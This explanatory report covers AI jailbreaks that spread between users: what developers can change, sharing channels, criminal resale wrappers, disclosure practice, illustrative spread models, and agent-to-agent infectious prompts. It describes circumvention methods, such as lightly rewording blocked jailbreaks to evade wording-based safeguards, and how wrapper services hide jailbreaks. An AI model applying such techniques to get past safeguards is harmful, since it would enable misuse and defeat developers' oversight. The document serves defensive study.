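# Response speed and interim access restrictions for AI jailbreaks that spread between users

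## What a jailbreak is, and what a developer can change after release

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards against misuse. Most of the models concerned are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and add other systems that screen traffic and look for abuse. A jailbreak is usually text, either added around a request or spread over several messages that lead up to it, so it is easy to copy. Once one person has a jailbreak that works, others can reuse it until the developer changes something. How quickly the developer can do so depends a good deal on which part of the system has to change.

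### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a library runs a chatbot about detective novels and has set it never to reveal an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is in one book, and the chatbot declines. The reader then adds some text around the same question, and the chatbot names the murderer. The added text is a jailbreak. It is narrow if it works only for this book, and universal if it works for almost any novel in the library. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer, so 80 endings from 100 attempts is a rate of 80%.

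Sources differ on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, uses the word for added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. One such text circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch and worked for almost any forbidden subject. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, focuses on jailbreaks that work for most questions within a single domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well companies protect their models, requires an attack success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. A claim that a model has been "universally" jailbroken therefore means little without knowing which domain the jailbreak covers and how many questions in that domain it works for.

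Narrow jailbreaks are far more common. Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its defences and gave participants eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the defences on the first question, four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the mean was 50. Anthropic cautions that it later deployed a different system, which used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer harmless requests.

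Jailbreaks also vary in how fully they succeed. Anthropic scored the answers from that challenge for useful detail and compared them with answers from a model without safeguards. The jailbroken answers were less detailed on seven of the eight questions. On one question, they averaged 5.1 points, against 8.6 for the model without safeguards. Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up, as Anthropic acknowledges. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, while someone who wanted to use the information might have kept asking for more detail.

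Attack success rates need similar care because each rate applies to a particular set of attacks on a particular configuration. A comparison of two models is valid only if the testers used the same attacks and configuration for both. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on a test of 15 models by the network company Cisco, which used both single messages and conversations in which the attacker could adapt to each refusal. The success rate was higher in conversations than with single messages for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73%, up from about 18%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (nearly 25%, up from a few percent), but it fell for Amazon's Nova models. Switching on reasoning mode in one xAI model cut its rate in conversations roughly in half.

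### Why developers plan for jailbreaks

Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The technical reason, according to CNAS, is that a model, or a classifier that guards it, learns where the line runs between requests to refuse and requests to answer from a finite set of examples. Because the possible requests are infinite, the learned line is an approximation and will be wrong somewhere. Better examples make the errors rarer and change where they occur. Anthropic notes that flaws in ordinary software are more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks are.

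Defences can still make jailbreaking harder. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, but found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It treats the failure to find one as a lower bound on what an attacker using the same method would have to spend. That interpretation is right, because AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and used it to get the model's help with cyberattacks.

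Skilled testers can still find jailbreaks quickly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. An outsider might need longer, because government testers sometimes get a head start. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave the institute's American counterpart early access to a product, which helped that team understand how it was built. But a few hours of expert work is little compared with the months a model stays in service, so a developer has to assume that somebody will find a jailbreak.

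### The layers a request passes

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, and the developer can place safeguards at several points along the way. Anthropic lists access controls, classifiers, safety training and offline monitoring as the layers around Fable 5, and OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its own models. A classifier (also called a guard or guardrail) is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them.

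The first layer, account and access controls, determines who may use the model and on what terms. For example, Anthropic lets some organisations use models without the classifiers' blocks after its staff vet the organisations by hand, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts that it rates as higher risk. Changing this layer means changing a rule on a server, without any training, so it can take effect almost immediately. However, a rule can sort users only by what the developer knows about them. When a US government order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

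Next, an input classifier screens the request. To change it, engineers collect examples of the new jailbreak, have a language model write variations on them, retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and check that it catches the attack without blocking too many other requests. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, with further delays, sometimes of days, before the new version was in service. It allowed one to ten days overall for adjustments of this kind. Attacks that expose a more fundamental weakness might need a new type of defence, which Anthropic expected to take weeks to months.

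A request that gets through then reaches the model, where refusal training provides a separate layer of protection. This safeguard is part of the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, which also hold everything else the model can do. This is the main reason retraining a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model. A classifier has one job, and engineers can test it on attacks and harmless traffic. If they train the main model further to resist a new jailbreak, they have to check that it still writes code, answers medical questions and refuses what it refused before. The model is also much larger, so each round of training costs more.

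Large improvements in this layer tend to arrive with a new model. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a new version can also resist jailbreaks less well. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two later models after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Developers rerun old jailbreaks against new models to catch such regressions, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra to have a refusal boundary that the company can make stricter for flagged users. This moves some of the slow work to before release, so staff can respond to a problem with a setting that already exists.

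An output classifier screens the model's answer during or after generation. Disguising a request is less effective against this layer, because a usable answer about a forbidden subject still has to contain the forbidden content. The classifier also doesn't depend on the model's willingness to refuse. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running. Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on how the term is defined. He got past one safeguard, but Anthropic reserves the term for getting past the safeguards it relies on for the gravest risks.

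Engineers change an output classifier in the same way as an input classifier, and newer designs make the two less distinct. In the system that Anthropic describes as its next generation, a detector that needs little computation monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both the request and the answer. The system adds about 1% to the computation required. Developers can also loosen a classifier after release. Anthropic later altered Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless questions than it did at launch.

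The last layer is the later review of logs. No user is waiting for a reply, so the developer can run slower, more capable classifiers over past conversations and have people examine what they flag. Engineers can change these classifiers without affecting the service. The review cannot take back an answer that a user already has, but the developer can learn from it that a jailbreak is in use and on which accounts.

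### Hosted models and downloaded weights

All of these changes work only if requests pass through the developer's systems. When they do, the developer can retrain one classifier and protect the model against every user at once, including those who already have the jailbreak. This is slightly more complicated when other companies resell access to the model. Anthropic, for example, restored access to Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July 2026 and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services "as quickly as possible".

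Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run on machines the developer doesn't control. The weights retain the refusal training, but they don't include the account controls, classifiers or logs, so a new operator has to build its own if it wants them. The developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot make anyone switch or recall the copies already downloaded. Anthropic's 2025 report treats the theft of its weights as a danger because a thief would have a private model without the company's protections. Someone who lawfully downloads published weights is in the same position.

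What the developer built in before release therefore matters more. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, says that a firm hosting a downloaded model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Gray Swan's tests found that downloadable models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. However, its most striking figures concern malicious instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, so the figures support the comparison only indirectly.

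### From first success to the next variant

For a hosted model, the response to a jailbreak that spreads runs through eight stages:

1. First success: someone obtains a forbidden answer with a new jailbreak.
2. Spread: that person passes it on, or others find it for themselves, and copies circulate.
3. Detection: the developer learns of it, from its own logs, a researcher's report, a public post or a partner.
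4. Severity rating: staff judge how much harm the jailbreak makes possible, perhaps on a common scale such as the industry draft in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.
5. Interim restriction: the developer temporarily limits who can use the model, or for what.
6. Fix: engineers build and test a lasting change, often a retrained classifier.
7. Rollout: they put the fix into service wherever the model runs.
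8. Return of variants: users alter the jailbreak until some version works again.

Real cases are less orderly: copies keep circulating during every later stage, a developer may restrict access before it has finished judging the severity, and a minor jailbreak may not need any restriction.

The exposure window is the time from the first successful use of a jailbreak until a fix or a restriction stops it working. Suppose a reader finds the library jailbreak at nine on Monday morning and posts it that evening. The library notices at nine on Wednesday morning, blocks all questions about plots at noon, and puts a retrained classifier into service at noon on Friday. The window lasted 51 hours, 48 of them before the library noticed. Without the restriction, it would have lasted 99 hours. Faster retraining could have brought Friday's fix forward, but it could not have shortened the 48 hours before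 the library noticed.

Anthropic's timings suggest that the same can hold for real systems. By its figures, retraining and evaluation together take at most two hours and forty minutes, while deploying the result could take days. In 2025 the company forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons-related questions would be available no more than one day in every five to ten. That forecast covers jailbreaks anyone can find with an internet search. If the finder keeps a jailbreak private, the system is still exposed, and the developer may not learn when the exposure began or that it happened at all.

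## How jailbreaks pass from one user to another

Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it publicly or with a few chosen people, which affects how many others can copy it and how soon the developer learns of it. The reader in the library example could post the text on a public forum, add it to a website that collects jailbreaks, share it in a closed chat group, or charge other readers to run their questions through it.

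| Channel | Who can obtain the jailbreak | Skill needed to use it | What the developer can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public posts | Anyone who finds the post | Copying and pasting, sometimes with small changes | The text, and requests that contain it |
| Prompt collections | Anyone who visits the site | Copying and pasting, often with ratings as a guide | The text, its ratings, and requests that contain it |
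| Closed chat groups and criminal forums | Members | Copying and pasting, often with help from other members | Requests that contain it, but not the discussion unless someone gains entry |
| Paid services | The operator; customers get only the answers | None | Requests from the operator's account, but not the customers behind them |

### What researchers measured in 2023

Much of what researchers know about free sharing comes from one early study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). The team collected 15,140 prompts (the texts that users give a model) dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They came from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The team classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that users had added, such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", and three people then checked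 a sample. The count therefore misses jailbreaks that nobody labelled. The study also misses well-hidden groups, because the team found its six Discord servers through a public directory.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active of these posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. That user also adapted jailbreaks written for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

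Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks in the data until August 2023, but websites supplied more than 75% from September. Such sites make copying easier by helping visitors choose which jailbreaks to use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how one of them, JailbreakChat, let users vote for jailbreaks that worked and against those that failed, and change their votes later. The site ranked jailbreaks by net votes, so newcomers saw the most successful ones first. Developers could use the same ranking to decide which jailbreaks to address first.

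Jailbreaks took longer to spread beyond closed groups. On average, they appeared on websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users asked one another not to post the text publicly, to avoid detection. A developer that watched only public sites would have missed this family for more than three months.

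The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similar texts, and the people who shared them may never have met. The team compared every pair of jailbreaks by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked texts into clusters. About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, two accounts shared the texts in each of these small clusters over 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

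Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger clusters spread because their jailbreaks worked, since users pass on what succeeds and write variants of it. Their tests support this only weakly. Jailbreaks from the large clusters succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small ones. Some jailbreaks that few people saw worked almost every time, so popularity is a poor guide to which ones should worry a developer.

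### How long the shared jailbreaks kept working

The study is often cited for a jailbreak that stayed online for over 240 days. That is how long people could find the text, which may differ from how long it worked. To measure how well jailbreaks worked over time, the team ran 55 from the large clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Most of these jailbreaks therefore survived at least one update and failed by November, but the tests don't show when between June and November they stopped working. Three jailbreaks from the small clusters, however, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version.

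The averages also exaggerate the jailbreaks' effect. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, including financial advice and political lobbying, and the March version answered 41% of them without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made a much larger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from about 5% to 52%.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this work and followed shared jailbreaks from their first appearance until they stopped working. Researchers still use the old figures. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), for example, cites the 131 communities in its account of how jailbreaks circulate.

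*PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and saw 42.9% of them first on Discord. The success rate was 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates are not comparable with the 2023 ones, since the models, questions and scoring all differed, but they suggest that a developer who collects jailbreaks from public sites will have to sort through many that fail. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) looked at real conversations with chatbots. It found that jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations and did not grow more complex over time, but it did not trace how a text moved between users.

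The closest recent work on lifespan studies a different attack, in which someone hides instructions for AI systems in a web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took pages that contained such instructions in October 2025 and checked archived copies from three, six and twelve months earlier. The same method might work for public posts of jailbreaks, though it would again measure only how long a text stayed online. The lifespans of 42 and 208 days describe ChatGPT's first year, so they are a weak basis for estimates about the models of 2026.

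### Paid access

Criminals began selling AI services soon after ChatGPT's launch. *Malla* (2024) searched for these services in 13,353 listings collected from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Some sellers offered their own models. The security company Rapid7 (2026) describes a later move towards "wrappers", which take a customer's question, add a jailbreak and send both to a mainstream company's model. In an early example, someone advertised a wrapper around xAI's Grok on a criminal forum in February 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

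A wrapper lets anyone who can pay benefit from a jailbreak, because the operator supplies the working jailbreak and the account with the model's developer. If the jailbreak fails, the operator can replace it without the customers noticing.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim moved from free sharing to a product. Maor works for Cato Networks, the security company that found Trim's posts. On 13 March 2026, Trim published a free guide to jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives the date as 31 March.) Trim wrote that he wanted to earn the forum's trust before selling anything. Another user confirmed in technical detail that the methods worked, and others built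 on them. Trim also told readers where to buy an unofficial access key for Claude for $4.

On 21 June he returned with a tool that scans websites for security weaknesses and relies partly on Claude Opus 4.8. Forum members could now use his work without following the guide. Maor calls the tool a commercially deployed platform but doesn't establish that anyone had bought it. The details he gives describe a launch, with free access for the first fifty testers and a search for partners who could make the tool profitable.

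Trim also said he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's text. The tool ran on Opus, so using that prompt doesn't show that he had jailbroken Fable 5. All but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved the older Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Stronger safeguards on the newest models may partly explain this, but so may the short time the public had access to them.

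Anyone could find the second commercial case, Kriminal.ai, through Google, without going to a criminal forum. The site promised unrestricted answers for $12.99 to $99 a month and claimed to be "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". (An API lets one company's software use another's.) For *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers at the security company ThreatDown read the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers. The code listed Grok as the main model behind every chat. The chatbot also named Grok when they asked what it was.

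Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, treats the site's code and the chatbot's own answers as two independent lines of evidence. The code is much stronger evidence, because an operator can make a chatbot give any answer about itself. The code also listed Grok 3 models, while the chatbot claimed to be Grok 4. The evidence for a link to Claude is weaker than the evidence for Grok. The code offered Claude for long documents, but nothing in it showed how the operators got access, and the chatbot didn't confirm the link. The site's claim of 2,300 active users is unverified, and its own total of 18,400 messages would mean an average of only eight per user.

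### What a developer can see of a resale service

ThreatDown points out that each company serving Kriminal.ai saw only its own part of the business. The payment company didn't see what people were buying, and the hosting company didn't see what the traffic was for. The developer of the underlying model can see more, because users' questions pass through its systems. ThreatDown found that Kriminal.ai added the same block of text to every request. An account that sends the same text with hundreds of unrelated questions should stand out in the developer's logs.

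Closing the account may not end the service if the operator can buy another key for a few dollars. Developers do find abusive accounts. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but its figures don't show how many accounts it missed or how many customers used each one.

Resale also attracts buyers who have no interest in crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an unofficial market for access to advanced models, which serves researchers in countries where developers don't offer the models and students who can't afford the official price. The developers' terms forbid this resale, but blocking a reseller may cut off many of these people along with anyone who uses a jailbreak. Stolen accounts create a similar problem. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that criminals openly advertise stolen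 session tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. A jailbreak sent with a stolen token appears to come from the token's owner, so the owner may lose access instead of the person who sent it.

### How jailbreaks change as they spread

When a shared jailbreak stops working, users alter it until some version works again. Jailbreaks in the 2023 data grew longer over the year, with peaks in length in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with users adding text to get past new safeguards, but it doesn't prove that they did.

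Users may share a jailbreak as an exact text, a template or an idea. If the library blocks the exact text that its reader posted, it will block almost no harmless questions, but a reader who changes some of the words may get past it. The library could instead block the template, meaning any text that closely resembles the original, even if it names a different book or has other small changes. That catches more variants, along with a few innocent questions that look similar. If readers tell one another only what sort of text works, each can write a version from scratch, and these versions share an idea but hardly any wording. To stop them all, the library would have to recognise the idea itself or check every answer for a revealed ending.

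Slight rewording can get a jailbreak past a block that depends on its wording. Shen and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of ChatGPT by putting a simple sum, one plus one, inside jailbreaks that no longer worked. The model refused to answer even that, so they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text, whatever the question. When they used software to change about 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective jailbreak rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Finding a version that did better than the original typically took fewer than ten attempts.

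A broader block would have caught more of these versions, but it would also have affected ordinary users. Most of the jailbreaks in the data resembled harmless prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game or story, so blocking every such request would have stopped a lot of innocent fiction.

Mutation also means that the ideas behind jailbreaks may have lasted longer than the 208 days that the large clusters from 2023 averaged. The clusters group texts by shared wording, so a completely rewritten jailbreak would count as new even if its idea was months old. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) likewise describes individual jailbreaks as ceasing to work when developers update their models, while the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible remains.

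### Whether to publish a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can speed or slow its spread by choosing whether to publish it or report it privately. Publication pressures the developer and warns people who rely on the model, but also gives everyone the text before a fix exists. A private report lets the developer start work while few people can use the jailbreak. That advantage shrinks if others are likely to find the jailbreak independently, which is one reason the draft severity scale that Resilient Cyber describes includes discoverability.

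Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who leads the safety organisation FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that when someone reports a jailbreak privately, often nobody at the developer receives the report. Among the leading developers, they say, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

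OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who report jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the researchers must first be accepted to the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one company may not be free to warn the others. Some researchers avoid these terms by posting their findings on X. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once Anthropic has agreed to the timing.

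Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want researchers to post powerful jailbreaks openly. They propose an embargo that gives developers a limited time to prepare a fix, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. How long the embargo should last depends on how quickly developers can fix the problem. Google has argued that problems of this kind need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers the feedback buttons in its products to a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a short embargo would protect users and still let researchers publish. It would often end before the fix was ready if fixes need the long-term work Google describes.

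An intermediary can withhold a jailbreak temporarily. Mozilla founded 0DIN (2026) in 2024 to reward researchers who report such flaws. 0DIN received one jailbreak that affected models from six companies in August 2025 and published a notice almost a year later, in July 2026. Another took four and a half months in 2025, according to 0DIN's notice. Both had low severity ratings, so these delays are weak evidence of how the programme would time the release of a dangerous jailbreak. For at least one jailbreak, 0DIN offers paying customers the complete prompts and variants for testing their defences, and gives everyone else a summary.

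In July 2026 the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it for a disclosure period. The claim remains unverified. Withholding the text stops others from copying it, but it also stops outsiders from testing how well it works and how many subjects it covers. Companies and researchers were already arguing that summer about how broadly jailbreaks worked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in June Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and that it called the jailbreak behind the US government's order potentially narrow. A developer that receives the withheld text can check whether a jailbreak is universal, but everyone else has to wait for publication or for an independent tester's results.

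## Why the speed of spread sets the time available

Once a jailbreak is circulating, the time the developer has to respond depends heavily on how fast it spreads. If the number of users doubles every day, a fix that arrives one day late allows about twice as much misuse, at least until most of the people who want the jailbreak have it.

### A model with made-up numbers

The model below is an illustration, not a measurement of any real jailbreak. Ten people have the jailbreak at the start, the number doubles every day at first, and at most 10,000 people would ever use it. Growth slows as users run out of people who don't already have it. Mathematicians call this pattern logistic growth. If N₀ is the starting number of users, K the maximum and r the growth rate per day, the number of users after t days is:

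N(t) = K·N₀·e^(rt) / (K − N₀ + N₀·e^(rt))

A doubling time of one day means that r is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that everyone who has the jailbreak uses it every day until a fix stops it completely at time T. If one person's use on one day counts as one user-day, total use up to the fix is the area under the curve:

Total use = (K/r)·ln((K − N₀ + N₀·e^(rT))/K)

| Fix arrives after | People who have the jailbreak | Total use so far (user-days) |
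| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 20 | 14 |
| 3 days | 79 | 101 |
| 7 days | 1,136 | 1,725 |
| 14 days | 9,425 | 41,200 |

Responding in 7 days instead of 14 halves the delay but prevents about 96% of the use. The effect of responding one day sooner depends on how far the jailbreak has spread. Moving the fix from day 7 to day 6 prevents about 840 user-days, nearly half the total for a day-7 fix. Moving it from day 14 to day 13 prevents about 9,200 user-days, but only 22% of the total for a day-14 fix, because most of the people who want the jailbreak have already had it for days.

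Solving the formula for T gives the time available. A developer that sets a limit of 1,000 user-days of misuse has about 6.2 days. With a limit of 2,000, it has about 7.2, so doubling the limit adds only about one day. The user doubling time matters more. With a limit of 1,000 user-days, the developer has 10.4 days if the number of users doubles every two days, but only 3.6 if it doubles every 12 hours.

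### Restricting access before the fix

A developer that needs seven days to build a fix can restrict access in the meantime. If a restriction stops 80% of use from day 1 to day 7, total use falls from 1,725 user-days to about 357. If it stops all use, the total is about 14 user-days, all from before the restriction began.

An imperfect restriction can prevent more use than a complete one that starts later, because use continues while the developer perfects the restriction. Stopping 80% of use from day 1 would leave 357 user-days, compared with about 440 if the developer stops all use from day 5.

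If news of the jailbreak spreads as before under either restriction, about 1,136 people will know the prompt by day 7, up from 20 when the restriction began, whether or not they could use it during the week. This matters only if the fix misses some variants, because all of those people could then start looking for them as soon as the restriction ends.

### When one user is enough

Total use is a reasonable measure for harms that add up, such as spam or small frauds. When a single person could do most of the damage, for example by using a model's help to build a biological weapon, the relevant measure is instead whether such a person has the jailbreak at all.

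Suppose one user in 1,000 could cause a catastrophe with the jailbreak and would try to. If users are a random sample, the chance that n users include at least one such person is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 2% for 20 users, 8% for 80 and 68% for 1,136. In the illustration, the chance passes 50% early on the seventh day, when about 700 people have the jailbreak.

The two measures can support different decisions. Delaying a fix from day 1 to day 3 adds only 87 user-days, which might be tolerable for fraud, but it raises the chance that a dangerous person has the jailbreak from 2% to 8%. By day 14 the chance is above 99.9%, but further delay still matters because it gives a dangerous person longer to work and lets more people like them get the jailbreak.

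The effect of a restriction that stops 80% of use depends on how it does so. If it blocks 80% of each user's requests, a determined person can keep trying, and the chance that a dangerous person gets through by day 7 stays close to 68%. If it instead shuts out 80% of the people who learn of the jailbreak after day 1, about 243 people can use the jailbreak by day 7, and the chance falls to about 22%. That figure assumes dangerous people are no better than others at getting around the restriction. It is probably too low, since they have more reason to try.

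The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, like the rest of the model. If it were one in a million, the chance on day 7 would be about 0.1%. The argument for responding within hours therefore depends on an estimate of how many people have both the ability and the wish to cause a catastrophe.

### What computer worms can teach

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, also spread faster than people could repair the weaknesses they used. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues described such worms with the same logistic equation and simulated how quickly a defence would have to react.

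The researchers compared two defences. Address blocking refuses all traffic from machines identified as infected. Content filtering refuses any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. To account for unusually bad outbreaks, they used the 95th percentile of at least 100 simulations instead of the average.

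Against a worm like Code-Red, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take two hours. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so it found a new victim about once every 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each machine sooner than that, the average machine infects less than one other and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering can take longer because a filter needs only one description of the worm to block every copy at once.

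Banning accounts resembles address blocking, since the developer has to find and stop each user separately. It is a weaker defence because address blocking cuts the connection through which the worm spreads, while banned users can still share the jailbreak on forums and in chat groups. Suppose the developer in the illustration bans each account one day after it first uses the jailbreak, and nobody returns with a new account. Total use by day 7 is still about 843 user-days, roughly half the total without bans. A filter that stops the prompt for everyone from day 1 would hold the total to 14.

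The main advantage of filtering prompts, as with filtering a worm's code, is that one change protects against every user. Both methods are less effective when the content varies. Moore and colleagues assumed that the worm's code stayed the same, and noted that if every copy looked different, content filtering would do no better than address blocking. Users do reword jailbreaks, so only a classifier that recognises many variants comes close to the favourable case in the simulations.

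When the simulated filters ran at the 100 largest internet providers, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the filters reacted. Unlike defenders of the internet, the developer of a hosted model can close this gap by screening every request to the model, though a gap remains if the fix reaches other companies' cloud services later.

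Jailbreaks, like worms, leave less time to respond when they spread faster. For a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, address blocking had to react within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. The worm reaction times themselves don't apply to jailbreaks, because Code-Red spread without human help, whereas a person has to read a jailbreak, copy it and try it.

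The distinction between containing an outbreak and repairing its cause also applies to jailbreaks. The team expected software patches to take days to write and test, and after Code-Red it took 16 days for most vulnerable machines to be fixed. They therefore valued blocking as a way to gain time for the repair, which is also the purpose of an interim restriction. They were less hopeful about limiting how fast each machine could contact new ones, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten but would still leave its growth exponential. Limiting how many requests each account may send is even less effective against spread, because it reduces what each user can do with a jailbreak without slowing the sharing.

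### Prompts that copy themselves between AI agents

AI agents could remove the human step that makes jailbreaks spread more slowly than worms. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and carry out tasks, often with a memory that lasts between tasks. Agents read one another's messages and files, so a prompt that gets an agent to repeat it could pass from agent to agent without anyone sharing it on purpose.

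Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out when such a prompt would spread and when it would die out. In their model, agents form random pairs in each round, and one agent in each pair questions the other. If the questioner carries the infectious material and its partner doesn't, the partner picks it up with probability β. Each carrier also has a probability γ of recovering in each round, for example because newer items push the material out of its limited memory. If c is the share of agents that carry it, then:

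dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. It has a factor of 1/2 because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. The second term counts recoveries. Without recovery, the equation is the same as the one for human users above, with a growth rate of β/2.

While carriers are rare, almost every partner they meet is uninfected, so each carrier causes about β/2 new infections per round and recovers with probability γ. The infection therefore dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, half of the agents end up as carriers. Doubling γ to 0.2 eliminates the infection. A defence doesn't have to protect every agent, as long as it makes β no more than 2γ.

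Above the threshold, a larger network gives the defender little extra time, because the number of rounds needed to reach a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a simulation of one million agents, an infectious image that began with one agent reached almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues calculate that reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds if every contact passed the image on and no agent recovered.

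These conditions favoured the attacker. The agents all used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and any agent could meet any other. The attacker also knew the model's internal details. Real agents run on different models and mostly deal with a limited set of other agents. A round also has no fixed length in hours, so the result doesn't show how long a developer would have to respond.

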